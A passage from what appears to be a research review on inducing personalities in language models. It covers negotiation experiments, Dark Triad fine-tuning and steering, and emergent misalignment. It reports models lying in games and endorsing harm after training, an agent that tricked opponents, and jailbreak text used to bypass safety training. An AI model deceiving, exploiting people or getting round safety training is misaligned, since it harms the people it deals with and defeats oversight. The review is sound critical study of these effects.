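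They also report that agreeable GPT-4 sellers conceded more, with a correlation of 0.26. This is less informative than it sounds, because their published formula adds up a term for every round:

concession rate = Σ log[(listing price − offer) / (listing price − seller's limit)]

The "concession rate" combines opening offers, concessions and the length of the conversation. A bicycle seller who offers $90 and then $80 scores −2.5, while one who offers $80 immediately scores higher, at −0.9, despite making no concession. Each extra round usually lowers the score, and agreeable sellers had fewer rounds.

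The final prices are better evidence that agreeableness changed the terms and not only the wording. But the prompts could include "generous" or "stingy", so lexical leakage may explain part of the effect. Huang and Hadfi don't report opening offers separately, but one of their examples shows why they matter. A very disagreeable seller quoted $80 for a speaker listed at $50, complained about "practically giving it away", and then came down to $60. It made a large concession and still sold the speaker for more than the listing price.

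In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (Noh and Chang, 2024), two GPT-4-turbo agents had six rounds to divide $100, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Each offer ended with the exact split, which removed the need to interpret prices from conversation. Each agent was high or low in one Big Five trait, which made ten kinds of agent. Of the 1,000 games, 64.3% ended in a deal.

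Agents low in agreeableness often failed to reach a deal, a milder version of the collapse in deals that Keluskar and colleagues saw with hostile adjectives. They earned the most when they did reach one, but the more accommodating agents earned more overall when failures were counted as zero.

Earnings per deal can exaggerate how well a hard bargainer does, because they leave out the opponents who refused to give in. When agents low in agreeableness made the first offer, they reached no deals with highly conscientious agents or with others low in agreeableness, so their average came from easier opponents. Comparing results against the same opponent avoids this problem. Against highly agreeable agents, agents low in agreeableness still got $67 of the $100 when they moved first and $59 when they moved second.

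Agents low in conscientiousness or high in neuroticism had the highest toxicity scores. They were also among the agents that low-agreeableness opponents exploited most, so using aggressive language and getting a large share were separate effects.

The offers clearly changed, but the prompts were close to bargaining instructions. Noh and Chang described highly agreeable agents with phrases such as "yields under conflict" and "defers", and agents low in agreeableness as "aggressive", "competitive" and "hardheaded".

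### Trading across several issues

With only one price to settle, a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. If there are several issues, the two sides can both gain by giving up what they care about least. In Noh and Chang's other game, agents divided 10 apples, 10 bananas and 10 crepes, which they valued differently:

| Item | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
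| Apple | $1 | $3 |
| Banana | $2 | $2 |
| Crepe | $3 | $1 |

Splitting everything equally gives each player $30. If player 1 takes all the crepes, player 2 takes all the apples and they share the bananas, each gets $40. A stubborn agent that insists on half of everything leaves both players $10 worse off.

Agents reached a deal in 89.0% of the 500 games of this kind. Those low in agreeableness had a much smaller advantage per deal, and highly agreeable and highly open agents earned almost as much. The best results for highly agreeable agents were close to the most efficient trades, in which neither side could gain more without the other losing. Agents low in agreeableness were less successful at finding such trades.

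Cooperation was easier in this game than in many real negotiations because the prompt told each agent what the other valued. An agent didn't have to ask questions or gain its opponent's trust to find a good trade. Warmth might matter more when each side has to decide how much to reveal.

Many agents were also willing to lose money rather than accept a bad offer. Of the 130 games that reached the last round, only 66 ended in a deal, although rejecting the final offer left both players with nothing. Noh and Chang suggest that agents rejected these offers out of spite, but a preference for fairness would have the same result.

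### Friendly language and actual concessions

Ratings of a negotiation can improve without any sign that the agent got better terms. In *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues* (Cohen, Su and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini agents with different Big Five traits haggled over Craigslist items. The researchers rated each agent on several scales, including how believable it was, how well it achieved its goal and how much it benefited financially.

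Higher agreeableness and extraversion significantly raised the ratings for believability and goal achievement. No trait significantly changed the rating for financial benefit, although each agent's goal was to make a deal as close as possible to its target price. Agents may have received higher goal ratings for reaching any deal, or for being pleasant. The believability result is unsurprising, since that scale partly measures whether an agent behaved consistently with its assigned character. The traits clearly changed the agents' language, including how hopeful, anxious or annoyed they sounded.

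A second experiment varied both personality and AI capability. A simulated job candidate, either high or low in agreeableness and extraversion, negotiated with an AI hiring manager whose prompt made it more or less transparent, competent and adaptable. Both agents used GPT-4o. Job terms that earned one side more points earned the other fewer. For example, a $120,000 salary gave the candidate 6,000 points and the manager none.

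The manager's capabilities made the conversation more balanced and led the two sides to build more on each other's ideas. The candidate's personality had a much stronger effect on emotional language and on the candidate's later ratings of the manager. Cohen and colleagues also recorded deals and points, but their written findings focus on the conversation and the ratings. Their conclusion that personality strongly shapes negotiation outcomes is broader than those findings support.

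In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) measured concessions directly. They gave agents the same Big Five prompts in four settings: getting acquainted, disputing a refund, agreeing on which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone. The partner had no assigned personality. The paper does not name the model behind the agents.

In the refund dispute, the agent started by asking for all its money back. Highly agreeable buyers gradually gave up more than 40% of the refund, while those low in agreeableness gave up less than 10% for most of the conversation. In the art task, the two agents began with opposite rankings of five works. The researchers measured how far the agent's ranking moved from where it started:

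SRD = Σ |initial rank − current rank|

A complete reversal would score 12. Highly agreeable and highly open agents reached 6 or 7 in the later rounds, while agents low in those traits stayed below 3. These scores reflect changes in the offers themselves, though the agreeable prompt included the word "cooperative".

Agreement depended heavily on the setting:

| Trait | Refund, high | Refund, low | Art, high | Art, low |
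|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

Every percentage is a multiple of ten, so there may have been only ten dialogues per condition. In that case, the agreeableness result in the refund dispute would be two deals against none, which could easily be chance. The difference in concessions is more convincing than the difference in deals.

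Han, Kwon and Gratch argue that agents adapt their personality to the situation, as people do, but simple word counts showed almost no adaptation. In all four settings, positive emotion words made up about 10% of the text from highly agreeable agents and just under 5% from those low in agreeableness. An agent could therefore use positive emotion words equally often in two tasks but have very different chances of reaching agreement.

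### Warmth and dominance in a large competition

The largest set of results comes from a tournament that researchers mainly based at MIT ran in 2025 and published in *PNAS* in 2026. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated 180,098 times, sometimes over a single price and sometimes over several issues.

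The researchers scored the prompts for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). Warmer agents reached more deals and claimed more value overall, but they earned less per deal than colder agents did. Opposing agents also reported greater satisfaction on a questionnaire after negotiating with warmer agents. Dominant agents claimed more value.

These findings are compatible because of how the competition scored failed negotiations. An agent that made no deal scored zero in a price negotiation and 500 out of a possible 3,500 points in a negotiation with several issues. When failure scores that low, an agent can accept worse terms and still score higher overall by reaching more deals. Warmth might have helped less if a good alternative buyer had been available.

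MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was told "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist", but also to "get every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. An agent can therefore be warm without offering generous terms when it is also explicitly told to bargain hard.

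The competition can't establish that warmth caused the better results, because the researchers did not assign warmth to the agents. People who wrote warm prompts may also have given their agents better advice about preparation or when to walk away. The winning agent, "NegoMate", had instructions to analyze its goals, priorities and limits before negotiating. Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", tricked opponents into revealing the offers they were prepared to make. The large number of negotiations doesn't solve this, since they all came from a few hundred prompts.

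It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the offers. Positive language, gratitude and questions were associated with more deals, and long conversations with fewer. But agents may thank each other because they have just agreed, and a conversation may run long because the two sides are stuck. Lower earnings per deal suggest that warm agents accepted worse terms, but some of the difference could come from deals with tough opponents that colder agents would have failed to close, as in Noh and Chang's games.

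### Setting warmth and dominance separately

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), two of the competition's researchers, propose a controlled version in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. They would treat warmth and dominance as coordinates, each on a scale such as 0 to 100. The two dimensions come from the interpersonal circumplex, a psychological model of how people relate to one another. An experimenter could test many combinations, including agents that are both very warm and very dominant, which the researchers say few human negotiators can imitate for long.

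The proposal, first posted in May 2026, would measure value claimed, joint value and the opponent's satisfaction separately, because the best combination for one might be poor for another. Experimenters could also vary the opponent's personality and the number of issues, or have an agent start warm and become more dominant near the end. Assigning these levels at random would deal with the competition's main weakness.

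The trait scores would still need checking, because Vaccaro and Curhan warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behavior as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that models may differ in how they respond. Lexical leakage is also a risk, because the two researchers equate dominance in a negotiation with advancing one's own interests, and warmth with concern for the other side.

Experimenters could separate the effect of the offers from that of the wording by using two conditions. In one, a fixed rule would set every price while the model wrote the messages in its assigned persona, so any change in deals would come from the wording. In the other, the model would choose the prices in that persona while a neutral template supplied the wording.

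## Dark Triad personas and unethical choices

People with strong Dark Triad traits are more willing to manipulate and harm others, so inducing these traits in a model seems a natural way to study how it might come to lie or exploit someone. However, it is difficult to induce the traits without also asking for the misconduct.

An early study, *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, July 2023), tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on two short tasks, but neither task gave the models a reason to lie. In one, someone wants to see an expensive item and asks the model which of two rooms it is in. In the other, the model decides which of two boxes to label as containing the item.

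Hagendorff then repeated the tasks after a Machiavellian prompt. It told the models that their wealth was at stake and that other people were rivals. They had to write about 100 words on how they would maneuver, even if that meant "using strategies that are unethical". The table shows how often they deceived the other person:

| Model and task | No prompt | Machiavellian prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, room | 9% | 53% |
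| ChatGPT, box | 36% | 49% |
| GPT-4, room | 0.4% | 60% |
| GPT-4, box | 23% | 91% |

The prompt supplies a motive and permission to deceive, though it doesn't mention lying. The model's unethical plan also stays in the conversation, where it can influence the next answer, as questionnaire answers did in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments. Each task has two options, so a model that picked at random would deceive about half the time. ChatGPT's results with the prompt are close to that, but GPT-4's 91% is well above it. Hagendorff also had to add text designed to get around the models' safety training, and did not test that text without the Machiavellian content.

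Models can deceive without any persona. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models announce their moves in games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them misrepresented their moves in some conditions, generally more often when doing so benefited them. A persona study therefore needs a baseline without the persona, even for behavior that safety training discourages.

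### Training on questionnaire answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models instead of using a persona prompt. They first gave 318 people the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire, along with moral dilemmas, a lying game and other tasks. They then trained seven models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Llama families on answers to other Dark Triad questionnaires.

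The training sets were tiny, with 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and up to 64 for psychopathy. For each statement, the model learned to reply that it strongly agreed or strongly disagreed, whichever was the "darker" answer. A fourth version of each model was trained on all three sets. Training on the opposite answers lowered Dark Triad scores, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the dark versions' higher scores.

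The researchers tested the models on 20 dilemmas. In half of them, harming someone would prevent something worse, so rules against harm conflict with the best overall outcome. In the other half, the harm would do too little good to be justified by either standard. In the lying game, the model knew which of two options paid another player more and could send a false message. In three trials, a lie would have earned the model more at the other player's expense.

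| Training | Machiavellianism score (1–5) | Narcissism score (1–5) | Psychopathy score (1–5) | Endorsed low-benefit harm | Endorsed high-benefit harm | Lies out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 |
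| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 |

Every kind of dark training increased every measure in the table. A few dozen short answers were enough to cause these large changes, which supports Lulla and colleagues' view that models already contain antisocial characters that a little training can bring out.

The evidence for three distinct personas is much weaker. Models trained on psychopathy scored higher on Machiavellianism than on psychopathy, and Machiavellian training raised psychopathy scores more than psychopathy training did. Lulla and colleagues emphasize that narcissistic models lied the most and that lying also predicted narcissism in people. But the difference between 1.62 and 1.43 lies is only about one standard error, even if every run is treated as independent. In the human data, the statistical model for narcissism predicted new participants' scores less accurately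 than guessing the average.

The training data also overlap with the tests. The Machiavellian models learned to strongly disagree that "There is no excuse for lying to someone else" and to strongly agree that they would cheat if they were unlikely to get caught, although Lulla and colleagues stress that the training statements contain no explicit instructions to deceive or endorse harm. Simple overlap can't explain everything, because the narcissism statements are mostly about vanity and leadership, yet the narcissism models lied at least as often as the Machiavellian ones.

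A system prompt may also have contributed. It told the models that they simulated personality profiles and should "emulate behavioral patterns associated with specific traits". Lulla and colleagues do not say whether the models still had this prompt during the tests. If they did, the models were partly following an instruction.

### Damage or a darker character

Lulla and colleagues warn that their trained models overfitted to the short answers in the training data, so they are of limited general use and follow instructions poorly. This matters for the results because a model that can no longer interpret a question correctly may answer it more or less at random.

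Answering at random would produce 1.5 lies out of three and endorsements of harm in half of the dilemmas. After training on all three traits, the models told 1.44 lies and endorsed low-benefit harm 44.3% of the time. In three other trials, the models could help the other player by telling the truth, with little or no loss to themselves. The number of these trials in which they were honest fell from 2.41 to between 1.81 and 2.31, also closer to 1.5.

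Endorsement of high-benefit harm is better evidence of a real change in preferences because it moved away from 50%, rising from 49.6% to 71.9%. The high questionnaire scores also rule out purely random answering. Still, a general tendency to say "yes, do it" could account for much of the moral result. Models endorsed high-benefit harm 27.3 percentage points more often than low-benefit harm before training, and 27.6 points more often after training on all three traits. They had become more willing to harm people in both cases, but the level of benefit affected their choices about as much as before.

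The gap shrank to 17.2 points in the Machiavellian models. Lulla and colleagues describe these models as strategically flexible about morality, but a strategic character should care more, not less, about what it gains from causing harm.

The researchers could also have trained the models on equally short and extreme answers about neutral topics, such as food or weather. Checking whether lies and endorsement of harm still rose would help to separate the effects of the induced personality from damage caused by the training itself.

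### Steering toward exploitation

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, induced the traits by steering Llama 3.3 70B with features from a sparse autoencoder. They looked for suitable features in two ways:

- By contrast: the model responded to 140 Dark Triad statements once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. The researchers chose the three features that best separated the responses, labeled "Manipulation and control", "Disregard for societal expectations" and "Acting without consequences".
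- By keyword: they searched the feature labels for related words and chose "Threats", "Narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts".

The effects were measured with the Short Dark Triad, the moral dilemmas and 12 new vignettes about situations such as taking credit for a team's work. The model rated each vignette from 1 to 5, and a higher average meant darker choices.

| Condition | Dark Triad score | Vignette score | Endorsed low-benefit harm | Endorsed high-benefit harm |
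|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrast features, strength 0.4 | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrast features, strength −0.4 | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Keyword features, strength 0.4 | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian persona prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

Berg and Lulla conclude that contrast features affect the processes behind behavior, while keyword features change only how the model describes itself. The vignette scores fit this conclusion, but the dilemma results do not, because the keyword features raised endorsement of harm about as much as the contrast features did. The comparison also favored the contrast features, because Berg and Lulla chose the number of features and the steering strength partly by how much the contrast features changed the vignette scores, then used the same settings for the keyword features.

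Steering away from the dark traits doubled the model's rate of endorsing low-benefit harm and nearly doubled it for high-benefit harm, when it should have reduced both. Narcissism scores also rose with steering in either direction. Perhaps any strong steering makes this model more likely to endorse harm, whatever the features represent. Berg and Lulla did not test random features, which would have shown whether that is true.

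The reported effect on the vignettes, d = 10.62, is so large mainly because the model gave nearly the same ratings in all five runs of each condition. The score rose by only 0.77 points and stayed below the middle of the scale.

About three-quarters of the increase came from four of the 12 vignettes, in which the model became more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage, claim credit for a team's work, retaliate for an insult and let a useful misunderstanding continue. On a separate empathy questionnaire, its callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its self-reported ability to read emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. Berg and Lulla point out that people with strong Dark Triad traits show a similar combination.

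They also write that the three features had more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. By their own numbers, this is not true for the vignettes as a whole, where the separate increases of 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32 add up to 0.85. A few individual vignettes did change much more when the researchers used all three features.

The system prompt told the model that it was taking a personality questionnaire and should reply with a single digit, so none of these results record actions, and a vignette rating is at best a stated choice.

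### Why fine-tuning raised lying and steering did not

Berg and Lulla claim that steering made the model more exploitative but not more deceptive. In the lying game, its answers were identical in every condition. It also kept giving the lowest possible rating to two vignettes about deception, one about hiding a defect from a car buyer and one about letting a colleague take the blame.

The lying game is poor evidence for this claim because even the Machiavellian persona prompt had no effect on it. When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model kept recommending option B. It seems to have favored B regardless of who benefited, so its answers don't show whether it was willing to lie.

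The two deception vignettes are more informative. Under the persona prompt, all 12 vignettes averaged 4.83, which is possible only if both deception vignettes scored at least 3. Their scores can therefore rise when the model adopts a more deceptive character, but they stayed at 1 under steering.

But there were only two vignettes, and exploitation and deception overlap. Letting a misunderstanding continue is a way of deceiving someone, and claiming credit for other people's work usually creates a false impression. In one of the moral dilemmas, the steered model also became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. A more accurate conclusion is that steering did not increase the two kinds of deception in those vignettes.

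Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has protected honesty more strongly than other kinds of good behavior. If so, the protection was not strong enough to withstand a one-paragraph persona prompt. Several other differences between the experiments could explain why fine-tuning raised lying:

- The fine-tuning data included statements about lying and cheating, while the three steering features were not specifically about deception.
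- Fine-tuning can change many features at once. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception as well as manipulation in four open models.
- Lulla and colleagues averaged lies across seven models, and the others may have responded to the payoffs even if Llama did not.
- Some of the extra lies may have been random answers from damaged models.

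The cleanest test would be to fine-tune one copy of a model and steer another, then give both a lying game in which the unmodified model has been shown to respond to the payoffs.

### Faking good and faking bad

All of these methods raised scores on Dark Triad questionnaires, but those scores are easy to raise. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, would adjust their answers to suit the occasion, as job applicants do. Each model answered about 1,000 multiple-choice questions per trait, based on everyday situations.

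The baseline prompt included a promise that nobody would judge the answers. Other prompts described an assessment but included no instructions on how to answer. Most models gave less Machiavellian and less narcissistic answers when the assessment was for a job at a psychological treatment center, and most gave more Machiavellian and more narcissistic ones when it was for a leadership job that involved decisions harmful to employees. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently, partly because many were already close to zero.

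Popa and colleagues then told the models to "project a ruthless strategic profile" for the leadership job. Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. The instruction nearly names the traits, so this result mainly shows that the models can follow instructions. The smaller shifts without an instruction are more interesting because the models had to infer what kind of person the employer wanted.

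In the legal version, the prompt suggested that a severe mental impairment might lead to treatment instead of prison. The effects were smaller there, which makes sense because someone trying to look impaired has little reason to look scheming. GPT-4.1 failed to give usable answers to 37% to 61% of questions in some explicit conditions, mainly in the legal version. Some of these failures may have been refusals.

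A higher Dark Triad score can come from a trained tendency, a steered feature, an instruction or a job description. To tell these apart, researchers would also need to vary the audience the model is told it has. For example, a model with a lasting dark tendency should still score higher than the same model without that training when both are told they are applying to a treatment center.

### Emergent misalignment

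Training can also make a model behave badly without describing a dark character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in response to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

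The insecure-code result is stronger evidence of broad change than the Dark Triad fine-tuning, because statements about cheating are obviously related to lying, while insecure code is not obviously related to dictators. The security-course comparison also suggests a control for Dark Triad training, in which researchers train a model on the same dark answers but attribute them to somebody else. If the answers change the model because of what they imply about its own character, attributing them to somebody else should reduce the change.

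However, when Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B, the educational control produced misaligned answers slightly more often than the insecure version (4.5–8.0%, compared with 1.8–5.2%).

Several studies suggest that harmful training strengthens characters the model learned earlier. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that could increase or reduce misalignment, and found that a small amount of harmless fine-tuning could reverse the misalignment. Nadaf compared an ordinary Qwen model's activations when it read the same text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. Blocking the directions found in this comparison during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. Adding the directions to the model without harmful fine-tuning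 produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

A dark character may only partly explain why a model behaves badly after harmful training. The model may also have lost some of its usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that such training weakens some features, and that strengthening them again can realign the model.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar loss when they asked four models to play 100 characters. After training on insecure code, the models' questionnaire answers became more extreme, and answers from the same character became less consistent. Measured consistency fell by 75% on average, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. Training on insecure code caused no detectable loss on a test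 of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still correctly answered all 300 questions in a simple instruction-following test. Lulla and colleagues' models would be easier to interpret if they had passed similar checks.

Emergent misalignment also separates self-report from behavior in a way that matters for the Dark Triad experiments. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each version whether it resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system, and separately took the most harmful of ten answers to each of 350 questions:

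| Training data | Described itself as misaligned | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

A safety check based on the models' self-descriptions would have missed half of these harmful models. In Berg and Lulla's vignettes, by contrast, keyword features made the model describe itself as darker without making its choices darker. A Dark Triad score, whether high or low, is therefore not enough to predict misconduct.

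### Dark traits in agents that can act

Almost all of this evidence consists of answers to questions. When Lulla and colleagues tested models, they left out the interactive tasks they had used in their human study, including two risk-taking tasks and a game about secretly seizing control of a computer resource. They argue that tasks with repeated feedback don't fit a test in which the model answers once. This is a limit of their test, since language models have played slot machines and foraging games over many rounds in other experiments.

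Very little is known about what a single Dark Triad agent would do with real tools. It might endorse hiding a product defect when asked about a vignette, but disclose the defect when it has to write the sales listing. It might also do the reverse, especially if dishonesty is the easiest way to finish the job. A useful experiment would give the agent an ordinary task with a profitable chance to mislead someone, and check the files and messages it produced. Neither the persona nor the instructions would mention deception.

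The existing methods would need work before anyone could run that experiment. Lulla and colleagues' models learned to answer in one short sentence, and they follow instructions poorly, so they might fail at a long task before they could cheat. When Berg and Lulla steered the model with five features instead of three, it gave valid answers to only three of the 12 vignettes.

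## Tool use, teamwork and rule-following in agentic tasks

Researchers have tested ordinary traits and working habits in agents that write code, plan a day or manage company records. Most of these tests measure how agents talk, plan and act. Researchers have barely tested whether a conscientious persona makes an agent follow rules.

### Hostile teams in programming and research

Besides the programming test, in which abusive Claude agents finished as much work as ordinary ones, Keluskar and colleagues ran a research task. Teams of five agents had to discuss a field and develop a new research idea, with 30 runs per condition. In both tasks, a language model used the same rubric to count the milestones each team reached.

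The hostile adjectives changed the conversations. In the programming teams, disagreements rose from 2% or less of classified messages to between 45% and 51% for Claude, GPT-4o and Grok-3. In the research teams, the share of questions, disagreements and suggestions rose from 57% to 81% for GPT-4o, from 58% to 93% for Grok-3 and from 72% to 92% for DeepSeek. The paper doesn't give these figures for Claude's research teams. The table shows the average number of milestones. "Milder" is the candid, independent-minded persona from the bargaining test.

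| Model | Coding: no persona | Coding: hostile | Coding: milder | Research: no persona | Research: hostile | Research: milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

In coding, only Grok-3's drop under the hostile persona was statistically significant. In research, every model except Claude reached significantly fewer milestones, and GPT-4o reached two-thirds fewer. With the milder wording, GPT-4o regained about three-quarters of what it had lost, so most of its drop seems to have come from the hostile words. Grok-3 regained only about a tenth of its loss, and DeepSeek even less.

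### Whether a code file protects the result

Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to what the teams had to produce. Code must follow the rules of a programming language and match a specification, which limits what can go wrong even when the agents are rude to each other. A research idea has no such constraints, so it suffers if the agents keep challenging each other and never settle on a proposal.

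Only GPT-4o clearly fits this account. Claude's hostile teams did no worse in either task, while Grok-3's reached about a quarter fewer milestones in coding and 30% fewer in research. DeepSeek's averages fell in both tasks. The coding results are also too imprecise to show that the effect differs between tasks. For GPT-4o, the 95% interval for the effect on coding ranges from a small improvement (d = −0.35) to a very large drop (d = 1.46), and the drop in research was d = 1.41. The hostile persona could therefore have harmed coding as much as research.

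The stable ratings of code quality are also weak support. GPT-4o, as the judge, gave the lowest possible quality score to every program that GPT-4o teams wrote without a persona, so the score could not fall. For all four models, average ratings of whether the code could run were between 1.2 and 2.4 out of 5, so much of the code probably didn't run and hadn't met the constraints that supposedly kept its quality stable.

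A pilot with a single hostile agent in each team also counts against the explanation. When that agent was second or third, Grok-3's coding teams reached only 7.1 or 7.6 milestones, fewer than when all three agents were hostile. DeepSeek's coding teams fell to 5.3 with the hostile agent second. A hostile first agent usually did less harm, and Keluskar and colleagues recommend using a disagreeable agent only as a lead critic, but DeepSeek's research teams did better with the hostile agent second (7.7) than first (6.1).

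Code that has to work would provide a better test of the account. In *Agents with Feelings?*, Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) gave 282 programming problems to teams made up of a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed tests, some of them hidden from the agents. They used four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and varied the agents' emotions rather than their agreeableness. Angry teams had 21% lower odds of solving a problem than happy ones, which would reduce a 30% chance of success to about 25%. Strict requirements evidently don't cancel every effect of a persona, although an angry persona may have harmed each agent's own work as well as the conversation between agents.

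### Conscientious programmers

Ding and colleagues also varied conscientiousness. Reviewers in highly conscientious teams asked for at least one revision on 74.8% of problems, compared with 58.3% in teams low in the trait. Despite the extra checking, the odds of a correct solution were 8% lower, and conscientious reviewers more often sent back code that already passed every test. Frightened teams behaved similarly, requesting revisions on 76.7% of problems.

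Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each persona as a description of 120 to 180 words, choosing three work styles that fit the assigned traits from a list that included attention to detail and cautiousness. Asking for another revision fits a reviewer with such a description, which makes this result less surprising.

The researchers emphasize a larger effect, a gap of 7 to 11 percentage points in the share of problems solved between the best and worst of 54 combinations of personality and emotion. Some gap would appear by chance among so many combinations, and the best combination for one model was rarely the best for another. How the combinations ranked on one model had an average correlation of only 0.05 with how they ranked on another, so an operator would have little reason to expect a combination that worked well on one model to work well on the next.

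Keluskar and colleagues found no significant effect of conscientiousness or openness on coding milestones and conclude that the disruption is specific to agreeableness. The evidence supports this conclusion for communication, but the test was too weak to show whether it holds for milestones. DeepSeek's milestone average was 6.8 with low conscientiousness and 5.7 with low openness, both below its 8.8 with the hostile adjectives.

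### Planning a working day

Researchers at Lancaster University have studied how personality traits affect planning in their SANDMAN system. It runs imaginary office workers on decoy computers, so that an intruder sees what looks like ordinary human activity. The workers need different habits to be convincing.

In the first experiment, Newsham, Hyland and Prince (2025), in *Inducing Personality in LLM-Based Honeypot Agents*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo plan 500 days under each of ten personas, one for each end of each Big Five trait. The extraverted persona, for example, was "outgoing, energetic, public". The model filled each day from a list of 16 activities, one of which was simply "work". The researchers highlight that the conscientious persona lengthened the average work slot from 63.9 to 85.1 minutes. But all ten personas lengthened it, and the number of work slots changed too. Multiplying the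 two gives a rough total for the day:

| Persona | Minutes per work slot | Work slots per day | Approximate minutes of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 1.18 | 75 |
| High conscientiousness | 85.1 | 1.11 | 94 |
| Low conscientiousness | 66.3 | 0.92 | 61 |
| Low openness | 82.3 | 1.18 | 97 |
| Low agreeableness | 78.8 | 1.32 | 104 |

As expected, workers with a highly conscientious persona planned more work and those with an unconscientious one planned less, but the least agreeable persona planned the most. Introverted workers had about half as many calls and meetings as workers with no persona, and more time for reflection and for themselves.

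Newsham and Prince (2025) followed up in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents* by testing whether the persona still mattered when the agent had to carry out a plan. They gave GPT-4o 500 finished schedules and asked it repeatedly to choose the next task until none remained. It moved work, email and planning earlier when given a conscientious persona, but put them off in favor of personal time, reading and social media when given a careless one. With an extraverted persona, it brought meetings and calls forward.

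These shifts make sense, but a persona built around discipline and hard work almost names the task called "work". Personas also disrupted the schedules regardless of their content. Without a persona, GPT-4o followed the given order for the first 53% of a schedule on average. This fell to 18% with the conscientious persona and to almost zero with the careless one. Even a calm persona, which suggests no particular order of tasks, reduced it to 33%. Comparing one end of a trait with the other is therefore more informative than comparing either with no persona. The agent did not do any of the tasks in either experiment, so a badly ordered day had no consequences.

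### Five vectors that reduce asking

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, used activation steering to try to control five tendencies in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter open model: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads pairs of prompts that encourage or discourage one of the tendencies.
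2. A sparse autoencoder turns the model's activations into a list of feature values, z.
3. A regression finds the weights, w, that best predict from z which kind of prompt the model read.
4. The autoencoder's decoder matrix, W, converts those weights back into a direction in the model's activations: v = Wᵀw. Yap adds a multiple of v while the model runs.

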